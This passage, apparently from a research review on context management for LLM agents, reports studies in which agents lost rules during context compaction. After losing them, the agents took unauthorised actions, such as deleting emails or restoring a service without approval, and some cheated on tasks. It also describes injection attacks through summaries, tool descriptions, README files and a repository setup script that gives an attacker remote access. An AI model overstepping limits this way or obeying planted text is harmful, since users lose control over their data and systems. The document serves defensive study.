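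A simple preference for newer passages causes other errors. Rewarding recent dates raised one re-ranker's score on changing facts from 62.4 to 77.8 out of 100, but lowered its score on stable facts from 60.9 to 40.3. A better instruction to the re-ranker raised the score on changing facts to 79.2 and lowered the score on stable facts only to 59.4. In *HoH* (2025), another benchmark of outdated information, a method that filtered out old passages also removed many relevant ones.

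Dates are only a rough guide to whether a passage still applies, because a new blog post can describe an old version of a library and a ten-year-old page can still be correct. A developer who knows that a project uses version 3 can limit the search to that version instead of guessing from dates. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that a system called VersionRAG, which tracks versions this way, answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

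*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that searching for relevant passages worked better than putting all the documents in the context, but that both could do worse than giving the model no documents.

*Harness Engineering* advises searching the repository's current files directly instead of an index, because code can change from minute to minute. But a direct search can still return outdated comments.

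### Mistakes that stay in the history

A model's earlier replies, including any wrong answers, remain in its context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) measured how well models recover when a user supplies a task's details gradually. In its experiments, a simulated user gave the model a complete instruction in pieces, with at most one piece per message.

In one task, a model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. Given only that he makes 20 an hour, it may answer three hours. A later message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours. By then, the wrong answer and the reasoning behind it are already in the context.

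Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when models received the complete instruction at once to 65% when they received it gradually. (The abstract's figure of 39% is presumably a relative loss averaged over models and tasks.) Performance fell even when the user sent only two messages. The models often guessed missing details, gave a full solution too early and then relied on it too much. The same model could do well in one run of a conversation and badly in another.

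Laban and Hayashi tested models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so their percentages don't describe today's models. The test in which files changed gives some newer evidence. Without help, GLM 5.2 often formed an answer from the false text and repeated it after the file was correct again. But an outdated file caused that mistake, whereas the models in the 2025 study made their own wrong assumptions.

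Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models get lost because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to handle long conversations. They report that their method for correcting this misunderstanding considerably reduces the performance loss. If they are right, clarifying the request early would help more than using a more capable model.

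A false belief can do more damage in an agent's list of goals than in an old reply, because the goals determine what the agent does next. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* quotes Google DeepMind's report on a Gemini 2.5 agent that played Pokémon. The agent sometimes recorded false information about the game in its goals and its summary of progress, then kept pursuing impossible goals, often for a very long time. The report does not measure how often this happened.

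Starting again removes the mistake along with everything useful in the conversation. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose a more selective method called Loci. It stores each of the assistant's interpretations separately. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates the probability that each interpretation excluded what the user wanted:

score of an interpretation = total probability of the options it excludes

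Suppose a user rejects a proposed flight. Loci now gives flight A a probability of 60%, flight B 30% and flight C 10%. The assistant has recorded two interpretations of what the user wants: a departure before 6 p.m., which excludes A and B, and a direct flight, which excludes C. Each interpretation's score is the total probability of the flights it excludes, so the departure time scores 90% and the direct flight 10%. The departure time is therefore probably the mistake. Loci deletes an interpretation with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middling score and keeps the rest.

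In conversations where the mistakes arose naturally, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional exchanges to reach the right answer than the best alternative. Loci requires a list of possible answers and a separate record of each interpretation, so it suits booking a flight much better than fixing a bug, where nobody can list every possible patch in advance.

### Can context quality be measured?

Bousetouane proposes scoring a context separately from the agent's behaviour, so that developers can find problems before they test the agent. Several language models score the context from 0 to 10 on each of seven criteria: clear role, adequate safety rules, consistent instructions, good tool descriptions, sufficient evidence, protection against planted instructions and efficient use of tokens. The overall score is normally the average of the seven criterion scores.

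The experiment used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. Each agent worked with a poor context, a well-structured one and a "hardened" one with extra safety rules, in 300 conversations of 25 turns.

| Context | Context quality (0–10) | Agent's behaviour (0–10) | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
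| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.68 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

Agents behaved much better with the structured context than with the poor one, which is good evidence that context affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the score predicts behaviour, because almost any sensible measure would rate the poor context lowest. The hardened context scored higher than the structured one, but agents using it behaved slightly worse.

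Bousetouane also reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.63 between individual criteria and the behaviour each should predict. The strongest, between sufficient evidence and resistance to invented claims, accounts for about 40% of the variation. But all seven criteria improved together when a structured context replaced the poor one, so each would probably correlate with most kinds of good behaviour. Bousetouane gives correlations only for the expected pairs. Changing one criterion at a time would show whether, for example, better tool descriptions improve tool use in particular.

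The evaluation is not fully independent either. Bousetouane belongs to the company behind the system, which uses language models to judge both context and behaviour, although the context score doesn't count towards the behaviour score. In an additional test, a document written with the poor context got only 2 out of 10 for resistance to invented claims, although the system's own check found no unsupported claims in it.

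None of the seven criteria separately measures whether information is current. The manual for version 2 could therefore score high on sufficient evidence, because it answers the agent's question clearly and in detail. Replacing a current manual with an outdated one of the same length would test whether the jurors notice.

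## What is lost when the context is summarised?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox even though she had told it to wait for her approval. She concluded that compaction had lost her instruction. Her explanation fits what happened, but an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context, and her account alone can't rule that out.

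Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar session 100 times in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, then asked it to suggest deletions but told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to carry on but did not permit any deletions.

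The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The message to carry on came only after compaction, so it might explain part of the difference. Comparing the sessions after compaction with one another avoids this problem. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries included the rule (8%), and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries omitted it (37%).

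When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because the summary had also changed the task. In one of their examples, the task changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the repeated rule would have contradicted the new task.

### How harnesses shorten a context

Most coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, use self-summarisation, in which the model doing the task also writes the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually trigger this when the context reaches 90% to 95% of the window. The agent then continues in a new context that begins with the summary, and when that context fills up, the model summarises it in turn. A detail missing from one summary will therefore be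 missing from all later ones unless the agent comes across it again.

The wording of the request for a summary also matters. Salle and colleagues used a request that lists six things to include. Five concern the work itself, such as which files are changing and what to do next, and the sixth is "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

Clearing old tool results is simpler than summarising and needs no call to the model. The harness keeps the most recent results, up to 40,000 tokens in Salle and colleagues' version, and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. The name and arguments of each call stay in the context, so the model still has a record that it read a file such as main.py, and can read it again.

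A harness can also save the full history to disk before summarising it, and include the file's location in the summary. Nothing is then lost permanently, but the agent still needs a reason to open the file.

Recursive language models avoid compacting a long input. The harness stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input and can pass those parts to further model calls, each with its own context window. The original text stays intact, but the model must still choose which parts to look at.

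Summarising may lose the most when the answer depends on nearly all of the input. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent based on GPT-5 summarised its context as it worked. It scored 70.5 on a test of research questions but only 0.1 on a test whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

### Summarising before the next question

A harness has to compact the context before it is clear what the agent will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as one-way communication. One party sees the whole history and sends a single message of limited length. The other party then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Known results about such messages therefore apply to summaries.

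Some loss is unavoidable when a summary is too short. Suppose a history records n unrelated yes-or-no facts, and the next question could be about any of them. There are 2ⁿ possible histories. If all summaries have the same length, shorter than n bits, there are fewer possible summaries than histories, so two different histories must share a summary. Those histories differ in at least one fact. When asked about that fact, even a better model would have the same text to work from in both cases, so it couldn't reliably answer correctly in both.

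The harness could wait for the question and then summarise the full history for that question. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. The harness would have to repeat this for every question, so agents summarise once and continue from the result. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

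Tirmazi and colleagues also distinguish between methods that select parts of the history and methods that write new text. They prove that, for some kinds of question, selection needs more space than writing new text, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. But selection either keeps an instruction in the user's words or drops it, whereas a newly written summary can turn a request for suggestions into an order to delete. Comparing the space each method needs doesn't capture this advantage of selection.

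In one test, Anthropic's compaction service received a list of 15,000 items and was told that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such checks, did much better in the same space. The test is harsh, because few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, and a language model can't easily write or read a Bloom filter.

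Most rules are far smaller. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used rules of about 47 tokens, which would fit easily into a summary of several thousand. A summary has to omit something because space is limited, but that doesn't explain why it would omit a short rule.

### Task scores hold up while rules disappear

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and training a small language model. They used one harness, OpenCode, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context an average of about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest.

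The threshold made little difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about 1 million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The study ran each task only twice per setting and excluded runs without a valid submission from the scores, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

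None of the other methods reliably beat self-summarisation. Saving the history to disk barely changed the two newer models' scores on the research papers, but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43. A developer who wants to use a cheaper summariser therefore has to test it with the model that will continue the work.

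Salle and colleagues think scores hold up because most of the agent's work is on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reopen its code and see how far it got. But in the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message also contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Once a summary replaced that message, the rules remained in the context only if the summary repeated them. A language model checked every summary for the three rules, and its labels mostly matched a human's on the 110 summaries that the human also labelled.

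| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Averaged across all three models, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the fifteenth 2.41, even though the models had been explicitly asked to include constraints.

The losses accumulated more slowly than the first summary would suggest. A loss of 0.92 out of three means that each rule had about a 31% chance of disappearing. If every remaining rule faced the same independent chance at each later compaction, the expected number missing after ten would be:

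3 × (1 − 0.69¹⁰) ≈ 2.9

The observed figure was about one rule lower. Differences between the models could explain this. Suppose that at each compaction, half of the runs have a 3% chance of losing each remaining rule and the other half have a 58% chance. After the first compaction, an average of 0.92 rules are missing, close to the study's figure. By the tenth, the first half still have about three quarters of their rules and the second half have lost almost all of theirs, so the average is 1.89 missing rules, close to the observed 1.93. A rule that survives the first summary may also be more likely to survive later ones, because it is now in a short text that the model will probably copy from.

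Even the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may not show what happens in a typical run, because part of it probably comes from a change in which models were being averaged. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted its context about five times per run on average, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The tenth summaries therefore probably came mostly from the two GPT models, which drop more rules.

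Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. A language model extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the context, then checked whether the next summary contained them.

| Kind of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---:|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what not to do or change) | 36.8% |
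| All instructions | 19% |

A second model, used as a check, classified 24.5% of all instructions as lost, but the broad pattern was the same. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. To add a button, for example, an agent needs the user's request for it but not the user's rule against changing the payment code, so a summary without that rule still looks complete.

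### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

In the real sessions, 81% of instructions survived compaction. Wang and colleagues report an average of only 17% in their main experiments. They wrote 15 constraints, inserted each into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and checked whether it was still there after compaction.

The two studies counted different kinds of instruction. Wang and colleagues tested only constraints, while more than a third of the instructions in the real sessions were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always kept. The categories in the real sessions closest to constraints are process instructions and scope exclusions, and summaries kept about 64% of these. Comparing only these categories with Wang and colleagues' constraints narrows the gap between the studies, but most of it remains.

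The artificial histories probably explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues made each long chat by joining pieces of about 128 separate conversations on average. They normally stated the constraint once, in the first message, so more than a hundred unrelated topics could follow it. A summariser might reasonably treat such an instruction as one that no longer applied. In the real sessions, by contrast, Salle and colleagues counted only instructions that still applied to the current task.

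The summarisers also differed. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or medium-sized open models, and included one method that kept only the last five turns and so lost almost every constraint placed at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the main comparison, kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the histories and the wording of the request, a range that an average of 17% does not show.

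Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that already existed in real bug reports, using the histories of agents that had worked on those reports. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of them, so the use of artificial constraints does not fully explain the losses. The method that kept only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because some agents had repeated the constraint as they worked.

The length of the history also had a large effect. With histories of 10,000 tokens from one collection, the best summarisers kept about 90% of constraints, but at 100,000 tokens they kept far fewer. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each constraint competed with ten times as much material for a place. A harness could reduce this competition by compacting earlier, but it would then compact more often and could lose constraints each time.

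For someone using a leading coding agent, the real sessions are the better guide, and their most relevant result is that more than a third of scope exclusions were lost. Neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate.

### What agents do when a rule is missing

A missing rule does harm only if the agent has occasion to break it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested five models on simulated office and engineering tasks that the agent could finish without breaking the rules. In some runs, the researchers removed the rules from the context, and in some they made a forbidden shortcut available. The percentages show how often the agent took an unauthorised action.

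| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55% |

The first column is zero by design, since an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist. The second column shows the effect of removing the rules. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live service, then wait for the release owner's approval. The shortened context kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the need for approval, and the agent restored the service without waiting.

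Ying and colleagues then compared summaries with and without the rules on four tasks. Agents broke no rules in 100 runs when the summary included them, but broke rules in 87% of runs when it didn't. Shortening the context was therefore harmless in these tasks as long as the summary kept the rules. The researchers left the rules out deliberately, so the 87% measures how often agents broke rules when the summary lacked them, not how often summaries lose rules. The rate across all ten tasks in the study was lower, at 62%, because these four had the highest rates of unauthorised actions.

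The models varied widely when the rules were missing, from 30% for Tencent's own hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7. Some agents evidently ask before taking a drastic step even when no visible rule requires it, so a cautious model gives some protection against a bad summary.

Chen connected the two steps by letting models write the summaries and then testing whether the agent broke the missing rule. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After unrelated work and a compaction, the agent received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in the full context. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

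The effect was much larger for company policies than for general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for rules such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Training already discourages a model from revealing personal data, even without the rule in its context, but the model can only get a company's spending limit from the context.

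Chen also had three models continue from one another's summaries. The table shows how often the agent then broke a company policy in 15 trials of each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main test came mostly from its summaries. When GLM continued from a DeepSeek summary, it broke the policy in 53% of trials. The agent also matters. With DeepSeek summaries, one agent broke the policy in 93% of trials and another in 33%. But the summariser has a larger effect. Averaged over the table, changing the summariser shifts the violation rate by about 51 percentage points, compared with about 26 for changing the agent.

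The 30% figure depends on how short the summaries were. Chen set a tight word limit to make the rule compete for space. When the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. An agent that writes summaries several pages long might do much better. Even so, violations also occurred with ready-made components that developers use to build agents. With the summary component of the LangMem package, DeepSeek broke the policy in 95% of 20 trials and GLM in 70%.

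To check whether length alone was responsible, Chen gave GLM the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, and GLM never broke the rule. That context was far too short to exclude length as the cause, since errors in uncompacted contexts often appear only at much greater lengths. In a second test, GLM broke the rule in 60% of trials when Chen removed it from a summary, and in none when Chen put it back. This is better evidence, and it shows that the missing rule caused those violations. In a real session, though, a very long context might make a model less likely to follow a rule even before any compaction takes place.

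The evidence from longer and more realistic tasks is weaker. Salle and colleagues report in their main text that cheating on the program-rebuilding tasks began before the first compaction. Their appendix shows this was true mainly of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in none of 10. Rules lost in compaction therefore can't explain most of Claude's cheating, but they might explain some of the cheating by the other two models.

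To test this, Salle and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction, then checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. It broke rules missing from the latest summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and rules still in it in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The rate was about twice as high for missing rules, but with so few violations, the difference could be due to chance. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had survived (19%), a difference that could also be due to chance.

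These low rates are consistent with the experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues. In both, the agent had an immediate opportunity to break the missing rule, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may go through ten compactions without any reason to use the internet. In practice, the damage from a lost rule depends mostly on how often the rule applies.

### Attacks that remove a rule

An attacker can try to make the summary omit a rule. Indirect prompt injection usually adds an instruction to the agent's context, but Chen tested planted text meant to get an existing instruction deleted. The attacker controlled only material the agent read, such as a document returned by a tool. In one version, a large amount of harmless text crowded the rule out of the summary. In the other, the document contained a request to leave the rule out.

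Overall, neither version made agents break the rule more often. They broke it in 26% of sessions with the bulky text and 28% with the planted request, compared with 30% under ordinary compaction. But the effect varied by model. GLM-5.1's rate rose from 0% to 22% with the planted request, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 4% to 19% with the bulky text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 19% to 0% with either version. Each of these per-model rates comes from only 27 sessions.

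Chen then tried several wordings of the request on three models, using only company policies. With the most effective wording for each model, violations reached 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude. Part of the increase from the 28% seen with the fixed request comes from the choice of policies and documents. The same kind of bulky document without any request produced violation rates of 85%, 40% and 40%, so the best wording added 15, 45 and 25 points. These gains may be somewhat too high, because Chen chose the best wording after seeing the results.

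The attack leaves the agent with an incomplete set of rules and no obviously malicious command. A later good-faith request from the user can then lead the agent to break one of the missing rules. An investigator would find an ordinary request followed by an ordinary action, and would have to compare the summary with the original history to discover the cause.

### Clearing tool results instead

Clearing old tool results avoids part of the problem because it leaves the user's messages intact. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared clearing with summarising on 500 programming tasks from a standard benchmark. In trial runs, tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so removing old ones saved a lot of space. The harness kept the results of the last ten turns and replaced older ones with a placeholder. Each entry shows the share of tasks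 solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Old results cleared | History summarised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

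Clearing tool results cut the cost by about half or more in four of the five setups. In four, agents also solved about as many tasks as they did with the full history. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which solved significantly fewer tasks with either method, and the fewest with summaries. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. In the newer study by Salle and colleagues, clearing tool results first and summarising only when still necessary scored about the same on the research papers as summarising alone.

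Clearing tool results works well for programming because the agent can usually repeat a call to get the same information again. But if the agent opened a file of project rules during the task, those rules are in a tool result, and the harness will eventually clear them. The model's own messages also keep accumulating, so a long enough session still fills the window.

Lindenbauer and colleagues' two methods both kept the system prompt and the user's original request word for word, so their experiment couldn't show the loss of rules that Salle and colleagues found when a summary replaced the whole history. Any harness that summarises could keep the same text, which would take up little of the context window when the original request is short. This wouldn't protect instructions that the user added in later messages.

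### Training models to write better summaries

The choice of summariser affects how well an agent performs its task as well as how well it follows rules. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of programming tasks, depending on the summariser.

They then trained models on both doing tasks and writing summaries at the same time, rewarding a summary only if the agent went on to complete the task. This raised the share of tasks solved by 5.5 percentage points for GLM-4.7-Flash and 6.6 for the larger GLM-4.5-Air, compared with the same models using summaries without this training. Z.AI, the company behind these models, has since used the method to train GLM-5.2.

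Li and colleagues chose not to reward the quality of a summary separately, because they doubted that anyone could specify in advance which details would matter. That reasoning makes sense for file names and error messages. But if the final test checks only whether the code works, the model can earn the full reward even when its summary drops a rule such as "don't touch the payment code". Training of this kind could improve task scores without making summaries less likely to drop rules, unless the reward also depends on whether the agent follows those rules.

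### Pinning rules

Chen proposes that the harness protect rules from summarising altogether. The method, called constraint pinning, has three steps:

1. The harness finds the rules in the context and stores their exact wording separately.
2. After each compaction, it inserts them unchanged into the new context.
3. It checks that the new context still contains them.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after ordinary compaction or the two fixed attacks. Pinning also didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the full context.

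A company that runs its own agent can pin a rule by putting it in the system message, which some harnesses never summarise. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from the user, and by 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory. Ordinary users often can't edit the system message, so the harness has to find their rules in the conversation.

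Finding the constraints is the less reliable part. Wang and colleagues used a separate model call to extract constraints from the history and add them after the summary. This preserved more than 90% of constraints in their three artificial settings. Telling the summariser to look for constraints worked much less well, preserving fewer than 40% in the joined-up chats. But an extractor that misses one rule in twenty could miss the one that protects an inbox. Chen's method also needs a rule that the harness can quote, so it can't preserve anything the user only implied.

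Rules can change or expire. An instruction not to act without approval should stop applying once the user approves. If the harness pins the instruction but the next summary omits the approval, the agent may refuse to do what the user has already authorised. The harness therefore has to keep later changes to a rule along with the rule.

An attacker can exploit this need for updates. When Chen placed a false notice in the recent part of the context that the agent's operator had replaced the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. A label stating that the conversation could not override the pinned rules reduced violations only to 10%. The model receives the real rule, the label and the false notice as text in the same sequence, so it can't reliably tell which of them the operator wrote. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules, one that text in the context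 can't imitate.

Pinning a rule keeps it in the context but doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, even without an attacker. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions just after the user had repeated the rule. An email tool that required the user's approval for every deletion would have stopped all of them, whatever the summary had left out.

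## How do attackers get text into the window?

Planted text does harm only if it enters the context, the agent obeys it and nothing outside the model stops the resulting action. The chances multiply:

chance of harm = chance the text enters × chance the agent obeys it once it is there × chance the harness permits the action

Suppose planted text enters 10% of an agent's sessions, the agent obeys it in 30% of those, and the harness permits the action half the time. The text then does harm in 1.5% of sessions. All three numbers have to describe the same text and agent. An instruction disguised as ordinary project notes may be both easier to get into the context and more likely to be obeyed than a crude one, so multiplying figures from different studies is meaningless.

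Most experiments measure only the second and third factors, because the researchers put the planted text in front of the agent themselves. An attack success rate of 85% in such a test therefore assumes that the text has already entered the window. In ordinary use, the chance of it entering may be far smaller, but it grows the more the agent reads. If one document in 1,000 contains planted text, an agent that reads 200 random documents per session will encounter planted text in 18% of sessions (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

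### What the attacker has to control

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where planted text can enter: retrieved documents, tool results, tool descriptions, stored memory, messages from other agents, and skills (packaged instructions that a user installs). Coding agents also read repositories and the discussions around them. The access an attacker needs to plant text varies widely.

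| Route | What the attacker has to do | What brings the text into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | Add a text to the collection | A search that ranks it high enough |
| Tool description | Run a tool server that the user connects, or alter someone else's | The harness, or a tool search |
| Setup notes | Publish a repository that someone opens | The agent, while it installs the project |
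| Issue (a bug report or request) | Open an account on the code-hosting site | An automated workflow that passes the issue to an agent |
| Instruction file | Get a change accepted, or write to the folder some other way | The harness, automatically |

An attack matters most when it gives the attacker something their access didn't already provide. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and the bill contains a hidden instruction to send the same amount to a second account. The attacker plants the instruction by taking over the tool that reads the bill or by altering the bill in transit. But someone who can do that could replace the account number instead, and the agent would pay them without any planted instruction. The hidden instruction would be a more serious threat if the attacker could add a comment to the bill but not change the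 rest of it.

### Documents written to be retrieved

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds a document to a collection so that a search will return it for particular questions. The document has to rank high enough to enter the context and then change what the model does.

Search programs rank passages by how well they match the question, whether or not they are true, which makes it easier for attackers to get text into the window. An attacker can write a passage to match one question, so it may match more closely than the page with the right answer, which comes from a manual written for many readers with different questions.

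Developers also affect the attacker's chances by choosing how many passages to include. Including 100 passages instead of 5 makes the needed one more likely to get in, but it would also let in a planted passage ranked 80th.

Anyone can publish a page on the open web. Company document collections often include text from outsiders too, such as support requests. In the NCSC's recruitment example, the system reads every CV, so the candidate's hidden text enters the context window without having to outrank other documents. If staff approve every document in a collection, the attacker has to deceive a staff member or take over an account.

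A planted passage doesn't need to contain an instruction to mislead a model. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers, even though the documents weren't attacks. A deliberately false document could have the same effect, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

Weng and colleagues included retrieved documents as one of six routes in a benchmark of 320 attacks, each written for a specific task. Across all six routes, agents without a defence did what the attacker wanted in 28.8% of cases. The researchers placed the attack text where the agent would read it, so this figure doesn't measure how hard it is to get a document to rank well.

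### Tool descriptions that steer the agent

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to exploit tool descriptions. An attacker can write a description that makes the model choose the attacker's tool over other tools, or one that changes how the model uses those other tools. The second attack can work even if the model never calls the attacker's tool.

Writing a tool description so that models will choose the tool is hard to tell apart from marketing. As Shi and colleagues point out, honest suppliers also want models to find and pick their tools. It becomes an attack when the tool does something the user wouldn't want, such as copying the data it receives. The attacker's description may not need to be very persuasive, since models sometimes pick the wrong tool from a short list even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

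Shi and colleagues illustrate the second attack with a user who wants to move money between two accounts. One connected tool backs up account information, and an attacker has added an instruction to its description to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. The agent never uses the backup tool, but it adds a step to send the email with the ordinary email tool. The attacker has not changed any tool's code, so checking the code would find nothing wrong.

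Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the descriptions of minor tools, such as a weather service, or run a server that offers them, but can't alter sensitive tools. This is realistic because a user may check a banking server carefully but hardly check a weather server. They tested the attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with simulated banking, travel and office tools. They changed the descriptions of rarely used tools to try to make the agent misuse common ones, for example by sending money to the attacker. The attack still succeeded relatively often against all five existing defences they tried. Agents also completed most of the users' tasks, so a user might not notice the attack.

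The test favored the attacker, however. Shi and colleagues changed 44% to 50% of the descriptions in each group of tools, far more than one bad server among several good ones would normally supply. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model. The study shows that attacks through tool descriptions can work, but a single malicious description might succeed much less often with a current model.

Tool search makes it harder for attackers to get text into the window through tool descriptions. If the agent searches for a way to transfer money, the description of an attacker's weather tool normally stays out of the context. The attacker has to write a description that the search returns for banking requests, which is retrieval poisoning with tools instead of documents. Users get limited protection from checking a server's tools when they connect it, because an MCP server can change its list of tools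 during a session.

### Setup notes in an unfamiliar repository

Developers often ask an agent to install a project they have just downloaded, and the agent follows the project's README. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a harmful step, disguised as normal setup, to 500 README files from real projects. Agents sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

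The attack still succeeded in about 91% of tests when the harmful step was in a document two links away from the README. The agent brought the text into its context by following the links, so a developer who checks only the README could miss the harmful step.

People were also poor at spotting the planted steps. Fifteen participants each reviewed three files for anything unusual, and none identified a malicious instruction. In more than half of the reviews they noted nothing unusual, and in another 40% they commented on grammar or wording. The test was small, but it suggests that a quick read before starting the agent isn't enough to catch planted steps.

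In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated an attack through a repository that looked clean. They work for 0DIN, a Mozilla security group that sells security products. The attack went as follows:

1. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running.
2. The agent installed the project's software, which stopped with an error message naming a setup command.
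3. The agent ran that command as a routine fix.
4. The setup script fetched text from an internet record under the attacker's control and executed it, which gave the attacker remote access to the developer's computer.

The text that the script executed was never in the repository, so the agent couldn't read it beforehand, and the attacker could replace it at any time. But the line that executes whatever it fetches is in the repository, where a scanner or a careful reviewer could flag it, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack. Their demonstration shows that the attack can work, but they don't report how many times they tried it.

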